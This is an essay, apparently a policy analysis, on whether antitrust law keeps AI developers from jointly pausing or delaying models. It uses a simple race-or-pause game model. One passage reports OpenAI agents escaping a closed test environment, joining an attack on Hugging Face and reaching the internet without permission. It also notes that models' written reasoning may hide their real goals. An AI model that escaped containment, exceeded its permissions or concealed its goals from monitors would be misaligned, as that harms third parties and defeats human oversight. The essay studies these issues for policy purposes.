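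The best evidence that antitrust law discourages cooperation among AI developers is Meserole's testimony that antitrust concerns had kept the Frontier Model Forum's members from discussing how to counter the distillation of their models. He said this publicly and under his own name. Lack of interest would not explain why the members avoided the subject, because distillation helps foreign competitors catch up with all of them. But three members already share information to detect distillation, so the law seems to have limited their cooperation without preventing it.

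A joint defense against copying need not slow anyone down. Another example in Just Security's article is more relevant to pace. Several companies might be willing to give the government more than the 30 days it requests to review a new model if their rivals did the same, but antitrust fears would probably stop them from making such an agreement. The article presents this only as a possibility and does not name a company that wanted a longer review.

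### What developers did without an exemption

Antitrust law did not stop AI companies from discussing safety with each other. OpenAI's Chris Lehane said on September 15 that the company saw no need for an antitrust waiver to coordinate on safety with Anthropic and Google DeepMind, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Says It’s Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026). The same day, International Business Times' *AI Giants Saying AI Is Moving Too Fast Discussed Creating a New* (2026) described private discussions among AI companies about a new safety body.

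Lehane's statement also deserves some skepticism, because a company already in talks with its rivals is unlikely to announce that it needs a waiver for those talks. The statement also does not make clear whether the companies discussed release dates.

In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for a pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. No developer paused, and Felstead says this was because none could be confident that the others would follow. A binding contract might have given them that confidence, but antitrust law would have been an obstacle to signing one.

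But other reasons were enough to prevent a pause in 2023. Amodei thought the models of the time were too weak to justify a pause, so Anthropic had little reason to want one even if it had been plainly legal. OpenAI would have risked its lead by pausing, because rivals could have kept training until they matched GPT-4. There is no public sign that the companies ever negotiated terms that a lawyer could have rejected. The letter is therefore weak evidence about 2026, when the heads of several developers say they want slower progress.

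OpenAI paused some of its work in 2026 without waiting for its rivals. In July, thousands of its agents broke out of a closed test environment, and hundreds of them took part in an attack on the AI company Hugging Face (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*). OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. It wrote in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on August 18, that its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. The company also wrote that tighter security had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", and estimated that its new monitoring used roughly 20% as much computing power as the models it monitored.

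The new safeguards did not stop an agent from sending questions to a public chatbot on September 20, even though it had no permission to use the internet. OpenAI stopped running its most capable models, then resumed training on October 1, according to KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*. Condon (2026) reported in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* that the company expects to "hit pause" again as new problems emerge.

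These pauses show that a developer can stop for safety reasons without a promise from anyone else, even when it loses a lot by doing so. But each lasted about two weeks or less, and smaller training runs continued during the August hold. OpenAI also had its own problem to fix, because its agents had attacked other people's computers. A company in that position has more reason to stop than one that only thinks the industry is moving too fast.

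Anthropic did not pause when OpenAI did in August. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that four days before OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic had said it would not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its own 186-page report. After the announcement, it maintained that those safeguards prevented the kind of misbehavior that might require such a pause. Anthropic could lawfully have paused too if it decided alone. Continuing did not break its June offer, which depended on several developers verifiably stopping. But Anthropic's stated reason for not pausing was confidence in its safeguards, which did not depend on antitrust law.

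Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that the duration and robustness of such efforts would depend on "market pressures" and on how hard it is for companies to verify internally that their models are aligned, meaning that they behave as intended.

### A game with two developers

A simple model can separate the effect of the law from the other reasons to race. Suppose developers A and B each choose to race or pause, with the following payoffs.

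| | B pauses | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | 4 each | A gets 0, B gets 5 |
| **A races** | A gets 5, B gets 0 | 2 each |

Racing is the better choice whatever the other company does, as in the first example of Askell and colleagues' model. By racing, A gets 5 instead of 4 if B pauses, and 2 instead of 0 if B races. Both therefore race and get 2 each.

Now suppose they sign a contract under which anyone who races pays a penalty *f*. If B pauses, A gets 5 − *f* by racing and 4 by pausing, so A also pauses as long as *f* is more than 1. With a penalty between 1 and 2, A would still race if it expected B to race, because 2 − *f* is more than 0. A penalty above 2 makes pausing the better choice whatever B does.

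Antitrust law changes this in two ways. A court will not enforce an illegal contract, so neither company can collect the penalty and racing is again the better choice for both. The companies also face possible liability as soon as they sign. If B pauses and the expected cost of that liability is *L*, A gets 5 − *L* by racing and 4 − *L* by pausing. The liability gives A a reason not to sign, but no extra reason to keep its promise, since it applies whether A races or pauses.

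Suppose the companies find a way to enforce the pause without a court. Each might deposit money with a trustee, who would hand it to the other company if the depositor raced. Even if this worked perfectly, the antitrust risk would remain. Say each company has a 20% chance of losing a lawsuit, and its share of the customers' proven losses is 4. Treble damages would be 12, so the expected cost is 0.2 × 12 = 2.4. This lowers the value of a joint pause to each company from 4 to 1.6, which is less than the 2 it gets by racing, so neither signs the agreement.

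With single damages, the expected cost falls to 0.2 × 4, or 0.8. The pause is then worth 3.2, and both sign. An existing statute limits some research ventures to single damages, but it does not cover a pause.

The lawyers' estimate of the risk matters as much as the size of the damages. The companies sign if they think their chance of losing is below about 17% under treble damages, or below 50% under single damages. If new guidance persuaded them that the risk was 15% instead of 20%, the expected cost of treble damages would fall to 1.8, and the pause would be worth 2.2, slightly more than racing.

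If there is also a rival outside the agreement, it catches up while A and B wait and takes some of their customers, which lowers the value of their joint pause from 4 to 1.5 each. Each would get 2 by racing, so they would not sign. The law no longer affects the outcome, because they would make the same choice even if Congress exempted them completely and courts enforced every penalty in their contract.

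More generally, let *V* be what each company gets from a joint pause before any legal costs. With a full exemption and an enforceable contract, the companies sign if *V* is above 2. If they face treble damages and rely on the trustee instead of a court to enforce the contract, they sign only if *V* is above 4.4. The law therefore changes the outcome when *V* is between 2 and 4.4. If *V* is above 5, a company no longer gains by racing while its rival pauses, so each would pause on seeing the other do so, without a contract. Anthropic's June offer makes sense if the company thinks *V* is above 5.

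Whether the pause holds can also depend on verification, because a penalty deters cheating only if inspectors are likely enough to catch it. Suppose the penalty is 3, but inspectors would discover secret training only a quarter of the time. The expected penalty is then 0.75, less than the 1 that a company gains by cheating, so the pause fails even if the contract is legal and a court would enforce it. For a penalty of 3 to deter cheating, inspectors would have to catch more than a third of violations.

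### What the model leaves out

The numbers are invented, and the model includes only what the companies gain or lose. It does not show whether a pause would be good for the public.

The companies in the model also choose only once. If they chose again every month, A would gain 1 in the month it cheated, but B would then start racing too, and A would lose 2 in every later month. Even without a contract, the prospect of losing B's cooperation could keep A from cheating. That prospect deters A less if one company might use a short lead to make a decisive breakthrough, because later months would then matter much less.

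In practice, some developers are ahead of others. The leader might value a pause that preserves its position, while a company that is behind might refuse the same terms.

The legal cost is also fixed in the model. In practice, damages would grow with the length of the pause, because customers would lose more from a longer one. If both companies signed and then secretly kept racing, customers might lose nothing, and a private plaintiff would have no damages to recover. But if only A cheated, it could still be liable for the harm that B's pause caused, because each member of an antitrust conspiracy can be made to pay all the damages. Legal fees and possible criminal penalties would add to the cost. An injunction could also end the pause early, leaving the companies with the legal bills and little of the benefit.

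### What would remain if the law changed

The outside rival in the model could be Chinese. Meserole testified that American models once led foreign ones by 12 to 18 months, and that distillation had helped reduce that lead to four to six months. The UK's AI Security Institute found a similar trend in the gap between the cyber abilities of closed models and those of open-weight models, which anyone can download. According to Just Security's article, that gap was 6 to 10 months in 2025 and 4 to 7 months in mid-2026.

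If these estimates are right, a six-month pause in training could eliminate the American lead, while a six-week pause would leave most of it. An exemption would therefore be much more likely to lead to a short pause than a long one.

The White House is another obstacle. In September President Trump agreed with China's president, Xi Jinping, to share information about AI dangers and coordinate on safety. But Condon reports that Trump then told journalists that the United States would not be "putting on brakes", because it was "leading China by a lot" and would stay ahead. Given that view, Trump might oppose a joint pause even if it were exempt from antitrust law.

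However, an outside rival may gain less than the model implies. Developers that learn by copying American models have less to copy if the newest ones are available only to trusted partners, so a delay in release could slow the followers too. According to Just Security's article, Saif Khan of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, is preparing an analysis of whether limited releases could partly restore the American lead. Limited releases would work only if companies with comparable models restricted access together. For this kind of delay, competition with China is a reason to cooperate, and antitrust law is a larger part of the problem. The argument applies less well to a pause in training, which stops the leaders' own progress.

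Some American companies may not want to cooperate. Hoffman (2026) argues in *An 'AI OPEC' is unlikely* that cutthroat competition comes naturally to technology executives, and that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta certainly does not want such an arrangement. (OPEC is a group of oil-exporting countries that coordinate their production.) An exemption would let willing companies agree, but it could not make Meta join them. If Meta kept training while the others waited, the effect would be the same as if a foreign rival did. OpenAI and Anthropic have also been preparing to sell shares to the public, which gives each another reason not to fall behind.

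Verification would also remain difficult. Developers would have to check that their rivals had stopped, and then agree on when the models were safe enough to start again. Even a developer's own staff find it hard to judge when its models are safe enough, and its competitors would know even less. Since the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI has acknowledged dozens more incidents in which agents it was testing took unauthorized actions, according to Kahn. KSL reports that outside evaluators found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal system in October. As one safeguard, OpenAI monitors the reasoning that a model writes out before it acts, but Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) notes research showing that this text does not always reveal a model's real goals.

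Felstead argues that the legal problem comes before these technical ones. That is true of checks the companies would have to design together, but each developer can invite outside evaluators on its own, as Anthropic has done. If several did so, they could build much of what a pause requires before Congress changed the law.

### When is the law the deciding factor?

Antitrust law is the binding constraint if removing that obstacle alone would lead developers to slow down together. For this to be true, each company would have to prefer waiting together to racing, even given what outsiders would do in the meantime. Each would also need a reliable way to tell whether the others were waiting. And at least one would have to be unwilling to wait as long without a promise from the others.

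Antitrust law is most likely to keep the race going when developers want to briefly delay releasing a specific dangerous capability. Suppose three American developers each have a model that is unusually good at finding software flaws, and everyone else is several months behind. All three would like to give software companies eight weeks to fix the flaws, but none will wait that long if a competitor might release first. They can easily verify the delay, because a company can't sell a model to the public in secret. The main thing they lack is a promise to each other to wait, which antitrust law makes risky.

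A general slowdown in training is a much less likely case because it would last longer, be harder to verify, and give Chinese developers and companies such as Meta more time to catch up. An antitrust exemption might be necessary for such an agreement, but it would not be enough.

Company records could show whether the law has already prevented a delay. The most convincing evidence would be a dated decision to hold back a model if rivals did the same, followed by legal advice that ended the plan. Evidence that the companies could not agree on the length of a delay, or that one of them refused to delay, would suggest that the law was not the obstacle. The *Buist* lawsuit could uncover some of these records. But the companies would probably withhold their lawyers' advice as privileged, so the plaintiffs might learn that a plan had ended without learning why.

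A company's other choices are also evidence of whether it sincerely wants to slow down. A developer that blames antitrust law for preventing it from slowing down can ask the Justice Department to review a specific plan, open itself to outside evaluators, and support a law that would bind everyone. Amodei has done the last two. A company that asked for an exemption but did none of these things would be harder to believe.

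The clearest test of whether antitrust law keeps the race going would be a change in the law. If Congress passed the Schiff–Banks bill, developers could delay models together to reduce six kinds of risk. One of them might then find that its new model could help a novice make a biological weapon, and that its rivals had similar models. If they still did not agree to wait, something other than antitrust law would be holding them back.

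If companies did agree to delays, it might still be unclear whether the bill was the reason, because Congress would be most likely to pass it after a frightening incident that would make companies more cautious anyway. Researchers could allow for this by comparing delays that the bill protects with delays that it does not, such as those meant to give workers more time to adapt. If only the protected kind became more common, that would be good evidence that the bill had an effect. The bill keeps the companies' notices confidential, so Congress would have to ask the Justice Department to publish at least the number of delays and the risks they addressed.
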